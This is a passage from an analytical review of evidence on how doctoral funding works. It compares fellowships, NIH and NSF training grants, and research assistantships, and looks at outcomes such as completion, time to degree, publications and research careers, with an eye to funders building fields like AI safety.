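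Shibayama's result is a good argument for paying students directly, because a supervisor who isn't paying for a student's time loses less when the student pursues their own ideas. However, the result is about how much autonomy supervisors gave, not how students were paid. A supervisor may still want a fellow's help on a grant project, and an assistant may have a supervisor who gives students a lot of freedom.

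*Early career training and development of academic independence* looks further into which responsibilities matter. It uses a 2018 survey of life scientists at Japanese universities who had earned their doctorates between 1995 and 2011, and analyzes the answers of 188 who had become faculty and supervised students. They recalled how much responsibility they had for five parts of their doctoral research: choosing the subject, forming the hypothesis, planning experiments, performing them and writing the paper. Only 46% had major responsibility for choosing the subject, compared with 68% for the hypothesis and 71% for writing.

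Scientists who had more responsibility for the subject, hypothesis and writing reached higher academic ranks. The researchers estimate that major responsibility for these tasks, compared with none, made people 37% more likely to become associate professors and 8% more likely to become full professors (both figures are probably percentage points). Responsibility for planning and performing experiments had no clear link with rank. An assistant who spends years running other people's experiments may therefore miss the experience that matters most, though the supervisor could provide it without changing how the student is paid.

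The pattern was different for original research, which the researchers measured by whether each scientist had recently published a paper that combined earlier knowledge in a new way. Scientists who had trained on unconventional topics, such as interdisciplinary ones, were more likely to have done so, but those who had held more responsibility were not. A student can get this benefit by joining a supervisor with an unusual research agenda, so a funder that wants original work in a young field like AI safety might gain as much from choosing such supervisors as from letting students pick their own topics.

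These results may overstate the value of autonomy. Supervisors may give more freedom to students who are already more capable, and the researchers could adjust for this only by using what students had published before the doctorate. The sample leaves out everyone who quit academic research, including any students who failed because they had too much freedom. The scientists may also remember having been more independent than they were. They reported more autonomy in their own training than they now gave their students, which the researchers attribute to bias.

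Neither study reports separate results for the first and last years of the degree, so it is also unclear whether autonomy helps more early or late. The survey of faculty compared the doctorate with the first postdoctoral job and found that responsibility predicted later rank only if it came during the doctorate, so students should probably get to run a project before they graduate. But the survey doesn't show how early they should start, because a student who followed instructions for two years and then designed a project could remember having had major responsibility, just like one who worked independently from the start.

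### Whether beginners need closer supervision

The main argument against giving beginners a lot of freedom is that they don't yet know which questions are worth asking or possible to answer. An experienced supervisor can stop them from spending a year on a hopeless project. A supervisor who must produce results for a grant also has a reason to check on an assistant's progress, and may pay less attention to a fellow whose work isn't part of that grant.

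Some evidence suggests that regular supervision helps students finish their doctorates. Shibayama and Kobayashi (2017), in *Impact of Ph.D. training*, used a national survey of 5,052 people who left Japanese doctoral programs in the 2012 academic year, 22% of them without the degree. *Impact of PhD Supervising Setting* analyzed the same survey and found that students whose official supervisor instructed them often were more likely to earn it. This may be partly because supervisors spend more time with students who are doing well.

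But supervision can also be too controlling. A survey of 1,243 doctoral students at a Danish university found that students were more independent when their supervisors gave more advice and less so when their supervisors exerted more control. Students were more satisfied when they got more of either, so satisfaction alone is a poor measure of whether they are becoming independent.

External funding may lead supervisors to give more direction. Wichmann-Hansen and Herrmann (2017) studied this in Denmark in *Does external funding push doctoral supervisors to be more directive?* Summarizing the result in a talk, Wichmann-Hansen (2024) said that students see their supervisors as more directive when the project has external funding. A beginner could find this direction helpful or too controlling.

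Defenders of fellowships can reply that fellows still have supervisors and work in their groups. Nearly all the outside fellows in the 2019 survey belonged to a research group, and NSF fellows were more likely than honorable mentions to publish with their supervisors. Freedom and guidance can also go together. *Early career training and development of academic independence* cites an international survey in which 85% of US respondents had chosen their own doctoral topic and 70% had received intensive guidance from faculty. If the same people answered both questions, at least 55% had both.

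This reply is a convincing answer to the idea that fellows work in isolation, but a student may belong to a group in which nobody has time for them. Training grants require regular supervision by attaching mentoring duties to the money. Fellowships could do the same without letting the supervisor choose the topic.

NSF's rules also let fellows postpone some of their research freedom. According to Matthews, they can work as research assistants in the two years of the fellowship when they don't draw the stipend. If the supervisor has grant money at the start, a new student could spend those two years learning on the supervisor's project, then use the fellowship for a project of their own. Students would get more direction at first and more freedom as they gain experience. Researchers could test whether this works by comparing fellows who use their funded years early with similar fellows who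 save them for later.

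## Training grants: NIH T32 programs and NSF traineeships

A training grant can free students from their supervisor's budget, as a fellowship does, while obliging the university to teach and supervise them. NIH had training programs before its current awards began in 1975. Former NIH trainees have published more and won more research grants than other biomedical scientists. But NIH gives the money mainly to strong departments, which then choose promising students, so it is hard to tell how much the training itself added.

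### How a T32 grant works

The T32 is one of NIH's National Research Service Awards (NRSA), which also include fellowships for individual students. An established researcher applies as the program's director. Under NIH's current announcement, the application must state how many trainees the program plans to support, for how long, and what training they will receive. The faculty should have recent publications and research funding in the program's area. The university also provides data on likely candidates, the faculty, and the education and careers of past trainees.

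Peer reviewers judge the application, and then an NIH advisory council considers it. An application due in late January goes to peer review in July and to the council in October, so the grant can start in December at the earliest. Reviewers see how past trainees did, so a department with many successful graduates has an advantage over one that is just starting.

The director then fills the places the grant pays for. A first appointment normally lasts at least nine months, and NIH tells directors to choose students who plan to stay in the program for at least two years, though other money can cover part of that time. Each NIH institute funds training in its own area, and the institutes support students at different stages of the PhD. NINDS, the institute for neurological disorders, supports doctoral students in their third and fourth years. At the University of California San Diego, a grant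 from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) helps pay for 30 first- and second-year students, according to The Scientist's *US Universities Reduce PhD Admissions in Response to Federal Funding Cuts*.

Most trainees also need other funding. *The NRSA Study and Comparison Groups*, a chapter of an evaluation that NIH published in 2001, covers people who earned doctorates from 1981 to 1992. The median recipient had 36 months of NIH training support in the biomedical sciences and 24 months in the behavioral sciences. Only about 10% of the biomedical recipients reported a traineeship or fellowship as their sole source of support.

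Besides stipends and tuition, the grant helps pay for travel, health insurance, program staff and mentor training. All the program's faculty must complete formal mentoring training and periodic refreshers. To renew the grant, the program must provide evidence that it met its training goals, and NIH expects it to publish summary data on its trainees' careers. These requirements give the program a reason to look after its trainees that a supervisor who hires an assistant may not have, but also a reason to appoint students who would have done well anyway.

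### How traineeships differ from NIH fellowships

Students compete in their own name for individual NIH fellowships, typically the F31. According to *NIH Announces Updates Across Training and Career Development Programs* (Neely, 2026), reviewers now give more weight to the candidate's preparedness and potential, the research training plan and the commitment to the candidate. Applicants no longer have to submit grades.

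NIH designed these fellowships to support specific research plans in the later years of the doctorate. Traineeships usually start earlier, when students are still taking courses and may not have a project. A student can therefore hold a traineeship first and a fellowship later, and NIH expects programs to prepare their trainees to apply for their own funding.

For a funder, the main difference between fellowships and training grants is who picks the students. NIH's reviewers can give a fellowship to a strong student in a department that has no training grant, but that student would have to move to become a trainee. A training program, however, can support a promising beginner who has no research plan to show a national panel.

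### The 2001 evaluation of NIH trainees

The 2001 evaluation covered about 12,000 people in the biomedical sciences who had received at least nine months of NIH training money. About 95% had held only traineeships, so the results are mostly about trainees rather than fellows. The evaluators compared the 12,000 with two groups who had earned doctorates in the same fields and years without this support. One group came from the same departments, where they had met the same admission standards and taken many of the same courses. The other came from departments without NIH training grants.

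The main results come from *Summary and Conclusions*, the evaluation's final chapter:

| Biomedical scientists | NIH trainees and fellows | Others from the same departments | Departments without training grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years enrolled in graduate school | 6.5 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Took postdoctoral training (%) | 77.9 | 59.9 | 47.6 |
| Research post (%) | 87.2 | 77.2 | 72.3 |
| Tenured or tenure-track post (%) | 39.3 | 29.1 | 32.0 |
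| Post at a top-ranked university (%) | 37.0 | 23.4 | 15.9 |
| Applied for an NIH or NSF research grant (%) | 46.3 | 35.0 | 26.3 |
| Won a grant, among applicants (%) | 66.8 | 55.0 | 47.0 |
| Articles after the doctorate | 12.8 | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| Citations per article | 28.5 | 24.7 | 18.9 |

The figures for posts describe people seven to eight years after their doctorates. The publication figures cover only people who graduated in 1981 or 1982, whose articles the evaluators counted up to 1995. A few prolific authors raise the averages. The median trainee or fellow published 8.5 articles, compared with 5 for others from the same departments and 4 for those from elsewhere, according to *Early Career Outcomes of NRSA Predoctoral Training in the Biomedical Sciences*, another chapter of the evaluation.

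Everyone in the table had finished a doctorate, so the comparison cannot show whether traineeships stop students from quitting. The evaluators estimated separately that 76% of NIH's trainees and fellows completed their degrees, about the same as in other merit-based national fellowship programs. They gave no rate for students in the same departments without NIH training money, which is a serious gap for a funder that mainly wants more finished doctorates.

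### How much of the difference is selection

The two comparison groups make it possible to separate differences between departments from differences within them. In success in winning research grants, trainees and fellows were 19.8 percentage points ahead of people from departments without training grants. Students in the trainees' and fellows' departments who had no NIH training money were 8.0 points ahead of those same people, so 40% of the gap reflects where people studied. The other 11.8 points separated trainees and fellows from other students in their own departments.

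By the same calculation, the departments' share is about 20% for years enrolled and for articles, between 33% and 44% for most other outcomes, and 60% for citations. The exception is tenure-track posts, which people from departments without training grants held slightly more often than the trainees' fellow students did.

Some of the departments' share may be a real benefit of the grants, because a training grant that pays for better courses or mentoring may also help students in the department who aren't trainees. Comparing trainees with these students would then miss part of the grant's effect. But NIH also gave the grants to departments that were already strong. About eight in ten biomedical recipients earned their degrees at institutions in the top quarter for biomedical doctoral programs.

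The differences within departments aren't all due to the training either. Trainees and fellows had started graduate school younger and were less likely to have earned a master's degree at another university. Earning one elsewhere by itself added about 16 months to enrollment time. They were also more likely to be in fields such as biochemistry, where a postdoctoral position is the normal next step. The directors presumably chose students partly on interviews and letters that the evaluators never saw.

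When the evaluators adjusted for recorded differences, most of the advantages shrank a lot:

- **Time to degree:** Trainees and fellows still finished sooner, but the difference was very small in fields such as biochemistry and neuroscience.
- **Postdoctoral training:** They remained about 5 percentage points more likely to take it in fields where nearly everyone does, and 10 to 12 points more likely in other fields.
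- **Winning research grants:** They still did better than others from the same departments, but NIH support explained only 3% of the variation in success. The difference from people trained elsewhere was only marginally significant.
- **Research posts, grant applications and publications:** NIH support made no clear additional difference.

These results may understate the benefit of a traineeship. For publications and grants, the evaluators adjusted for whether people had done a postdoc and whether they had a faculty job. If a traineeship helps someone get a good postdoc, and the postdoc leads to more articles, this adjustment removes that benefit from the estimate, as the evaluators recognized. The results may also overstate the benefit, because the evaluators had no direct measure of talent or motivation. The evidence that traineeships lead more people into postdoctoral training is therefore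 much stronger than the evidence that they make people more productive scientists.

The evidence is even less clear in the behavioral sciences. The evaluation covered about 2,400 recipients there, who had usually received less support. They finished in 7.3 years, versus 8.2 for others from the same departments, and were more likely to apply for research grants (36.1% versus 22.0%). But those who applied were not reliably more successful, and NIH support had no effect on publications after adjustment.

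### Early and late support

After adjustment, trainees whose support began in the first three years of the doctorate finished about 10 months sooner than those whose support began later. The evaluators suggested that early money lets students concentrate on their courses instead of working as assistants, which could be a reason to fund beginners. But the comparison also favors early support because a student first appointed in year five must still be enrolled then, so the late group excludes everyone who finished quickly. Programs may also give early places to their best new students.

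A funder also needs to know how the same students would have done as research assistants, which can't be determined from the evaluation. Its comparison groups included people with all kinds of support, and the evaluators concluded that they could not say whether traineeships work better than other ways of paying students. Later researchers used an instrumental variable to compare NIH trainees directly with research assistants.

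The results apply only partly to computer science. In much of biomedicine, a postdoc is the usual route to a research career, so a traineeship that leads to one has probably helped the student. In AI safety, someone who goes straight from a doctorate to a research job may be just as successful as someone who does a postdoc first.

### NSF's interdisciplinary traineeships

NSF also gives training grants to universities, but mainly to encourage research across fields. It began the Integrative Graduate Education and Research Traineeship (IGERT) in the late 1990s and replaced it with the NSF Research Traineeship in 2014. These programs might bring together students from several departments to take shared courses and work on a common problem.

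NIH's results are a poor guide to these programs because a student who learns a second field may take longer to finish and may publish less at first, even if the training works as intended. A fair evaluation would compare trainees with similar students in the same departments and check whether their later research combines fields. The Japanese survey that linked unconventional training topics to original work gives some reason for optimism, but it did not test traineeships.

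This model could suit AI safety, where a student may need machine learning along with, say, philosophy or public policy. A student on a fellowship can look for courses in other departments, but a training grant can pay faculty to create a new one. That is worth paying for only if a university has enough interested students and faculty. Few computer science students hold traineeships, so computer science departments have little experience with the model.

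### The case for more traineeships

In 1998, the National Research Council, which advises the US government, recommended replacing research assistantships with training grants and fellowships. *Improving Graduate-Student Mentorship by Investing in Traineeship Grants* (2022), a memo written for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, also supports traineeships. It argues that paying students out of their supervisors' grants leads to unreasonable workloads and poor mentoring, which cause stress and drive students out, and that students need more intellectual freedom to pursue disruptive ideas. When a university program holds the money, it can set standards for mentoring and offer services that no single supervisor provides.

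The memo recommends traineeships at every federal agency that awards at least $100 million a year in research grants, and expanding NIH's own program to match the growth of the agency's budget. It doesn't propose cutting assistantships. New money could support additional students, whereas moving money out of research grants would mainly change how existing students are paid and leave supervisors with less to spend on their projects.

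The memo calls training grants "a proven way" to strengthen mentoring, but its evidence is weaker. Its figures match the 2001 evaluation's, and several compare NIH's recipients only with people from departments that had no training grants. For example, it reports that 87% of recipients held research posts, compared with 72% of that group, but omits the 77% figure for others from the recipients' own departments. It also says that 37% of recipients held faculty positions, compared with 16% from departments without grants, but those figures cover only posts at top-ranked universities. For all tenured and tenure-track posts, the gap was much smaller, at 39% against 32%. None of these figures measures the quality of mentoring.

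The argument about supervisors' power is more convincing than the statistics, and it fits the evidence that students find it hard to leave a supervisor who pays them. But the memo also recommends some remedies that don't require traineeships. Agencies would make supervisors write a development plan with every student on a federal research grant, and universities would consider mentoring when they promote faculty. A funder could attach such conditions to a research assistantship, although a student who left would still lose the pay.

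### Objections to training grants

Training grants involve a lot of administrative work. The university has to assemble data on faculty, applicants and former trainees, train its mentors and report on outcomes, and it may wait most of a year for a decision. NIH also reimburses overhead at a flat 8% of direct costs, excluding tuition, fees and equipment, instead of at a rate negotiated with the university. These terms could discourage a small department, though a large program may spend less effort per student than if each student applied for a fellowship. A private funder could require much less administrative work than NIH does.

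A second worry is that the money goes to established departments. Conte, Schnell and colleagues, in *Trends in NIH-supported career development funding*, studied NIH's awards to academic medical centers in even years from 2010 to 2018. Fourteen institutions received 36.5% of the money for fellowships, training grants and career awards. The same institutions received 39.3% of all NIH money in the ranking, so this money was slightly less concentrated than NIH funding overall. The figures combine doctoral training with awards to postdocs and faculty, so they don't show how concentrated T32 grants alone are.

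Concentration may be good for the students who get places, since strong departments can offer experienced supervisors and more courses. It is a bigger problem for a funder that wants to build up a young field. If only a few universities have enough AI safety faculty to run a program, a training grant will add students there but do little for a lone professor elsewhere.

The third objection is that federal training grants exclude most foreign students. NIH's rule would be especially restrictive in computer science, where most new doctorate recipients are on temporary visas. But the rule applies only to federal money, and a private funder could let a program choose students of any nationality.

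### Changes to NIH training grants in 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025, NIH canceled a large number of training grants. The Transmitter's *NIH nixes funds for several pre- and postdoctoral training programs* reported that NIGMS had ended several programs, many of which supported scientists from underrepresented groups. Two of them, the Initiative for Maximizing Student Development and G-RISE, were for graduate students. The reasons were mostly unclear, but some termination letters cited the programs' diversity, equity and inclusion goals. One program director at the University of Puerto Rico's Río Piedras campus estimated that the cancellations would leave 43 students there without funding.

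ASBMB, the US society for biochemistry and molecular biology, put the loss at 55% of NIH's research training programs, including half of those for graduate students. This figure seems to count types of program rather than students or dollars. AAMC, the association of US medical schools, counted 862 training and career development grants that NIH had terminated by early June 2025, including 122 T32 grants and 269 F31 fellowships, which are awarded to individual students.

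AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) shows that the number of training and career development grants kept falling in fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The number of NIH grants of all types fell from about 64,000 in 2024 to 56,600 in 2026, even though NIH spent its full budget for outside research in both years. Kim's *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (NPR, 2026) also reports that steady total spending hid deeper disruptions.

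Many award notices also came late in the fiscal year, which ends in September. Late notices are a particular problem for training grants because programs have to admit students months before they arrive. NIGMS had funded the program at San Diego for 35 years, but the grant was due to expire that summer, and the program's associate director told The Scientist that its renewal was uncertain. If such a grant lapses, the program can lose all the places the grant funded at once, and the university has to find other money for current trainees or admit fewer new students.

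NIH has kept the T32 but is standardizing it. In April 2025, NINDS ended its own announcements and joined the general NIH competition, so its programs lost extra money for a statistician and outside speakers (NINDS, 2025). NIGMS will move its doctoral programs in basic biomedical research to the general competition, starting with applications due in January 2027, and will merge its 12 training areas into eight. According to Neely, one of the new areas will require trainees to spend two or three months at a biotechnology firm.

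## Fellows and research assistants compared: Cornell, US biomedicine and Portugal

The 2001 evaluation compared NIH trainees with students on every other kind of support. A funder choosing between fellowships and assistantships needs a narrower comparison, which only a few researchers have attempted. In US biomedicine, research assistants were more likely than fellows and trainees to go into research jobs. A study in Portugal found that students with their own grants published more than students on research projects. The two studies measured different outcomes, so their results don't necessarily conflict, and the Portuguese result is less certain than it first appears.

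### Time to degree at Cornell

An early study by Ehrenberg and Mavros (1995) used Cornell University's data on its doctoral students. Cattaneo's dissertation, *Essays in Higher Education* (2014), reports that in mathematics, students on research grants took 4.54 years to finish, compared with 4.82 for teaching assistants and 4.83 for students with other support. The pattern was different in other disciplines.

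The gap between research grants and teaching is a little over three months. Teaching takes time away from research, so some delay is expected, but professors may also have hired the mathematicians who were already making the fastest progress. The figures are of little use for judging fellowships, because they compare research grants with teaching and with everything else combined.

Time to degree can also mislead because it leaves out students who quit. Suppose eight students finish in five years and two in eight years, for an average of 5.6 years. If the two slower students had dropped out instead, the average would have been 5.0, which looks better even though the university produced fewer doctorates.

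In the UK, Wright and Cochrane (2000) found that 66% of students funded by the Research Councils, the main public funders, submitted their theses successfully, compared with 58% of students with other funding. As with the NSF fellowship, part of the gap may be because stronger students got the council money.

Jones-White and Glushko (2013) studied 681 people who had earned doctorates at the University of Minnesota. According to Cattaneo, students with university grants or teaching assistantships were more likely to finish in any given year (a higher "completion hazard") than students without them, and students with loans were less likely to. At Cornell, teaching assistants took longer than students on research grants. The two results are compatible, because the Minnesota comparison included students who were borrowing. Teaching may be worse for a student's progress than paid research but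 better than having no university job.

### The 2012 advice to NIH

Much of the interest in comparing fellows with assistants comes from a June 2012 proposal by a working group of outside scientists and NIH staff. The group advised NIH to support a larger share of its graduate students on training grants and fellowships, and a smaller share on research grants. NIH's *Biomedical Research Workforce Working Group Report* (2012) explains that the number of students on research grants had grown substantially, while the number of traineeships and fellowships had stayed about the same. Yet NIH had no way to check the training that students on research grants received, as it could by reviewing training grants.

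The working group also thought that a training grant could improve a program for students who weren't on it, because the university might extend the same training to everyone. It wanted reviewers to consider how all the doctoral students in the relevant programs fared, not only the trainees. This would also give programs less reason to put their most promising students on the grant and neglect the rest.

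The working group wanted to change the mix of funding without increasing the number of graduate students. It also wanted programs to prepare students for careers outside academic research, because the share of biomedical PhDs in tenured or tenure-track posts had fallen from about 34% in 1993 to about 26%. It recommended introducing changes gradually, testing new ideas in pilot programs and evaluating the results rigorously.

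The argument for training grants was thus mainly about oversight. It is reasonable, but better oversight doesn't guarantee better scientists, and the 2001 evaluation had found few clear benefits for trainees after adjusting for their other advantages.

Students' funding has not shifted in the direction the working group wanted. NCSES reports that in 2019, 42.2% of full-time doctoral students in biological and biomedical sciences were supported mainly by research assistantships, 19.3% by fellowships and 11.7% by traineeships. By 2024, the share on assistantships had risen to 47.1%, while the shares on fellowships and traineeships had fallen. These figures include money from all funders, so the trend may be different for students funded by NIH.

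### More traineeships, more students

Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016), in *Training the scientific workforce*, examined what effects the working group's advice might have. They used surveys of US biomedical departments that grant PhDs, and of those departments' new graduates, to estimate how NIH traineeships and fellowships affected enrollment and how students' main form of support affected their chance of taking a research job.

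Simple comparisons would be unreliable for both outcomes, so Blume-Kohout and Adhikari used instrumental variables. A growing department may win more training grants and admit more students without one causing the other. Students who choose a traineeship over a job in a particular laboratory may have different career plans.

The supply of NIH money is an attractive instrument because one student's career plans have almost no influence on it. The number of training places in a program depends on NIH's budget and on reviewers who judge the whole program. But reviewers favor strong programs, whose graduates might do well anyway. Comparing the same program in years with more and fewer training places would avoid much of this problem, provided that NIH's research funding and the job market did not change at the same time.

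Blume-Kohout and Adhikari found that more NIH traineeships and fellowships increased a program's total graduate enrollment, particularly of women. Displacement was therefore incomplete, since otherwise enrollment would have stayed the same.

However, Blume-Kohout and Adhikari found in earlier work that more NIH research assistantships also typically increased enrollment in biomedical programs, according to *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, a study of the market for biomedical scientists. When Congress doubled NIH's budget, professors hired more students to staff their laboratories, and the number of assistantships grew roughly in proportion to universities' research funding in the life sciences.

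A broader study, *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is consistent with these findings. It uses differences in government support across agencies and over time, and suggests that supporting one more doctoral student with government money leads to about one more PhD.

The enrollment result is therefore a better argument for spending more on students than for choosing traineeships in particular. If NIH moved 100 places from research grants to training grants, the students gained might roughly equal those lost, which would suit the working group. If NIH added 100 training places and left its research grants alone, enrollment would grow. The working group wanted to avoid that, but a funder trying to expand a small field might welcome it.

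The effect on women could be a separate reason to choose traineeships and fellowships. It may arise because universities use fellowships to recruit women and minority students, as Kinoshita, Knight and colleagues (2020) describe in *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients*. If so, a new fellowship without any effort to reach women might not have the same effect.

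### Research jobs after the doctorate

Blume-Kohout and Adhikari found that PhDs who had mainly been research assistants were more likely to take research-focused jobs in the United States than those who had mainly been trainees or fellows. Kinoshita and colleagues put the difference at 4.6 to 11 percentage points. Taken at face value, this difference implies that moving 100 students from assistantships to fellowships would lead to roughly 5 to 11 fewer of them starting out in research.

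Funding a new fellowship can still increase the number of researchers if it brings in an additional student, even one somewhat less likely to choose research than a research assistant would have been. The estimate matters most when a funder must choose between fellowships and assistantships for the same number of students.

The estimated effect is also quite uncertain, with the top of the range more than twice the bottom. The enrollment result suggests another problem. If more traineeships attract people who would not otherwise have started a doctorate, the students who enter in generous years differ from those who enter in lean years. The additional students may be less committed to research, in which case an instrument based on the supply of traineeships would make traineeships look worse for research careers than they are.

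Other evidence suggests a smaller gap. NSF fellows and matched honorable mentions were about equally likely to take a research job, and the study's margin of error just excludes a 4.6-point disadvantage for fellows. However, that comparison covered many fields, and not all the honorable mentions were research assistants. In the 2001 evaluation, NIH trainees and fellows held research posts more often than other graduates of their departments, but the difference was no longer clear after adjustment. Neither study rules out an advantage for assistants in biomedicine, but together they are a reason to give more weight to the lower end of the range than to the upper end.

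The first job after a PhD is also a limited measure of a biomedical career, because we cannot tell from it who will still be a researcher ten years later, run a laboratory or do important work. According to NIH, among people who earned biomedical doctorates in 2001, the median age was 32 at graduation and 37 at the start of a tenure-track post. Many spend the years between as postdocs, and some then leave research.

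Whether a non-research job is a bad outcome depends on the funder's goals. About 18% of US-trained biomedical PhDs worked in science-related jobs that didn't involve research, such as managing grants at NIH or managing people at a biotechnology company. The working group wanted reviewers to value such careers. A fellow who becomes an NIH program officer is a success by that standard, but counts against fellowships in the study. The result matters more to a funder that wants more researchers.

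### Whether closer supervision explains the gap

Kinoshita and colleagues suggest that assistants might have an advantage because supervisors rely on assistants' work for their own output, and so have more reason to train them closely than to train fellows who are funded from outside.

This explanation fits the 2019 survey of doctoral students, in which assistants credited their funding more than fellows did with improving their research and teamwork skills. Employers who run large research projects presumably value those skills. But the survey didn't follow students into jobs, so it cannot show that the training led assistants into research.

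The gap may also arise because fellows have more time to explore other work. Some of the engineering fellows Denton and colleagues interviewed had used their freedom to do internships. A student who tries a policy job and likes it may leave research even after learning as much about it as a research assistant would. Requiring fellows to spend time on a team project could help if missing skills explain the gap, but it would do little to keep fellows who leave for work that suits them better.

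Assistants may also get research jobs through their supervisors' contacts. An assistant on a large project may meet collaborators who are hiring, and the supervisor can recommend the assistant for the kind of work they have done together. This is a benefit of working closely with a supervisor, but it would raise the number of assistants who get research jobs even if the assistants were no better trained than fellows.

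If fellows left graduate school with generally weaker skills, they might also have more trouble finding work. Kinoshita and colleagues examined how many new PhDs were looking for a job but had no specific prospects when they graduated. They used a national survey of people who earned doctorates from 1977 to 2016 and limited their analysis to the roughly 284,000 who were US citizens or permanent residents.

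| Looking for work with no prospects (%) | Research assistants | Fellows | Teaching assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological sciences | 15.7 | 16.4 | 22.6 |
| Engineering, including computer science | 17.8 | 15.8 | 23.7 |
| Physical sciences | 15.5 | 13.6 | 23.2 |

Fellows were not clearly worse off than research assistants. They were slightly more likely to have no job prospects in biology and slightly less likely in the other fields. Teaching assistants did worse than both groups in every field, by about 6 to 10 percentage points. These raw rates don't show what caused the differences. They also cover all kinds of jobs, so fellows could have found work as easily as research assistants but chosen research less often.

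A different mix of students can also create a gap between fellows and research assistants. In biology, women made up 49% of the fellows but 42% of the assistants, and women were more likely than men to have no prospects, however they were funded. If the fellows had the same proportion of women as the assistants, the share of fellows with no prospects would fall from 16.4% to about 16.0%, removing more than half of the difference. Any comparison of careers has to allow for the mix of students, especially if fellowships bring more women into a program.

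### Individual grants and project jobs in Portugal

*PhD funding as a determinant of PhD and career research performance* (Horta, Cattaneo and Meoli, 2018) is the study whose results favor individual funding. It reports that Portuguese PhD grants, compared with research project grants, had a positive effect on publications and citations, both during the doctorate and later in the career.

A Portuguese PhD grant is much like a fellowship. Students usually send a research proposal to the national science foundation, where a committee evaluates it. The grant lasts one year and can be renewed for up to four. Students can't take another job. They need their supervisor's recommendation to renew the grant, so the supervisor keeps some power over the money.

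A student funded by a research project grant works as an assistant on someone else's project. The lead researcher or a project committee chooses candidates with the skills the project needs. The job may last only as long as the project or one part of it, so a student may have to work on several projects to fund a whole doctorate. The doctoral topic is often related to the project, but the student's tasks may have little to do with the dissertation.

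Cattaneo's dissertation contains a 2014 version of the study with detailed results. This version uses a representative survey of 4,095 people with doctorates who lived in Portugal at the end of 2009, and counts their journal articles up to 2012. The researchers matched people who had received either kind of grant with people who had paid for their doctorates from salaries, savings or loans. They matched them on traits such as age, gender, field and the time between the previous degree and the doctorate, which left a sample of 2,488.

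The table shows how each group differed from people without a grant, after further adjustment. The 95% ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome | Individual PhD grant | Research project grant |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per year during the doctorate | +0.038 (0.005 to 0.071) | +0.061 (−0.019 to 0.141) |
| Yearly citations per article from the doctorate | +0.34 (0.14 to 0.54) | +0.29 (−0.13 to 0.71) |
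| Articles per year after the doctorate | +0.113 (0.033 to 0.193) | +0.019 (−0.155 to 0.193) |
| Yearly citations per article from after the doctorate | +0.20 (0.01 to 0.39) | +0.27 (−0.10 to 0.63) |
| Articles per year with co-authors abroad, after the doctorate | 0.000 (−0.016 to 0.016) | −0.041 (−0.068 to −0.014) |

Cattaneo concludes that PhD grants help and project grants don't, because most estimates for PhD grants are statistically significant and the positive estimates for project grants are not. But this doesn't show that PhD grants are better. During the doctorate, project grants have a larger estimated benefit for articles, and the estimates for citations are similar. The estimates for project grants are just much less precise, probably because fewer people held those grants.

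The clearest sign of an advantage for PhD grants in total output is an estimated difference of 0.094 articles a year after the doctorate. The margin of error is roughly 0.19 in either direction, so the difference could easily be due to chance. PhD grants have a clear advantage only in articles with co-authors abroad, of about one article every 24 years.

The career estimates are also adjusted for how much people published during the doctorate, so they leave out any benefit a grant had on later output by raising output during the doctorate. In the study, each additional article per year during the doctorate was associated with almost one more per year afterwards. If that link is causal, the total career benefit would be about 0.15 articles a year for PhD grants and 0.08 for project grants, which narrows the difference further.

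These 2014 results therefore only weakly support the published article's conclusion, which describes a direct comparison between the two grants. The effects are also small in absolute terms, since an extra 0.038 articles a year adds up to about 0.15 articles over a four-year doctorate. The relative increase is sizable, though, because matched students without grants published only 0.13 articles a year.

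Selection could also explain some of the advantage. The committees that award PhD grants read research proposals, and people who write good proposals may also be better at publishing. The researchers had no data on people's publications before the doctorate or on their supervisors. They also matched grant holders with people who had no grant, rather than matching holders of PhD grants with holders of project grants, so the two kinds of grant holder could still differ in ability or ambition.

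Even so, Cattaneo gives plausible reasons why students on projects might be at a disadvantage. They may have heavy workloads and administrative tasks, and may write papers that don't contribute to the dissertation. When a project ends, they may have to join another on a different subject, which makes it hard to develop a coherent line of research. These problems come from short, unrelated jobs rather than from a supervisor's control of the money.

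### Funding type and time to degree in Portugal

The researchers also reported that the type of funding made no difference to how long people took to finish (Horta 2019, *The impact of Ph.D. funding on time to Ph.D. completion*). This is evidence against the idea that project work seriously disrupts a doctorate, since students who keep changing projects should take longer. But everyone in the sample had finished, so the study can't show whether one kind of funding led more students to quit.

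Among the 2,253 people in the study, all of whom had studied full time, those with funding did take longer to finish than those without it. Horta, Cattaneo and Meoli suggest in a blog post about the study that funded students wait to finish until they have publications to show employers. Publishing more was associated with finishing sooner for funded students and later for unfunded students, but only in science, engineering and related fields.

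The waiting explanation is possible, but students whose research is going well tend both to publish and to finish. The finding is mainly a reason not to treat a short doctorate as a sign of good funding. A student may do well to spend another six months turning a dissertation into papers, but might not be able to afford it without funding.

Studies that compare funded with unfunded doctoral students tend to find that funding helps, but they don't help a funder choose between fellowships and assistantships. Nisticò (2014), in *The Effect of PhD Funding on Post-degree Research Career and Publication Productivity*, studied people who earned doctorates in Italy in 2004 and 2006, using the share of places with government scholarships in each program as an instrument. Funding raised the chance of working at a research institution by about 60 percentage points among students who would have missed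 out if their program had offered slightly fewer scholarships. This estimate should be treated with caution, because the raw gap between funded and unfunded students was only 18 points. Nisticò counted fellowships, research assistantships and teaching assistantships all as funding.

### Why the results differ

The US and Portuguese results can both be true because a group can publish more while sending fewer people into research. Suppose 70 of 100 fellows become researchers and publish ten articles each, while 78 of 100 assistants become researchers and publish eight each. The fellows would produce 700 articles and the assistants 624, so fellowships would look better in a study of publications and worse in a study of jobs. A funder would have to choose between eight more researchers and 76 more articles.

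The countries' job markets make this more likely. About 80% of the grant holders in the Portuguese survey worked in academia, compared with fewer than half of US-trained biomedical PhDs. In the United States, funding could influence whether people stay in academia, go to a company or leave research. In Portugal, where most people with doctorates stayed in universities, it could affect how much they published more than what kind of job they took. The survey also covered only people living in Portugal, so it missed anyone who had left to do research abroad.

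Research assistantships may also differ between the two countries. In a US biomedical laboratory, the paid project can become the student's dissertation, and the supervisor needs it to succeed. A Portuguese student who is hired for a particular skill and moves between projects gets less of this benefit. If this difference explains the results, the quality of the project matters more than who holds the grant.

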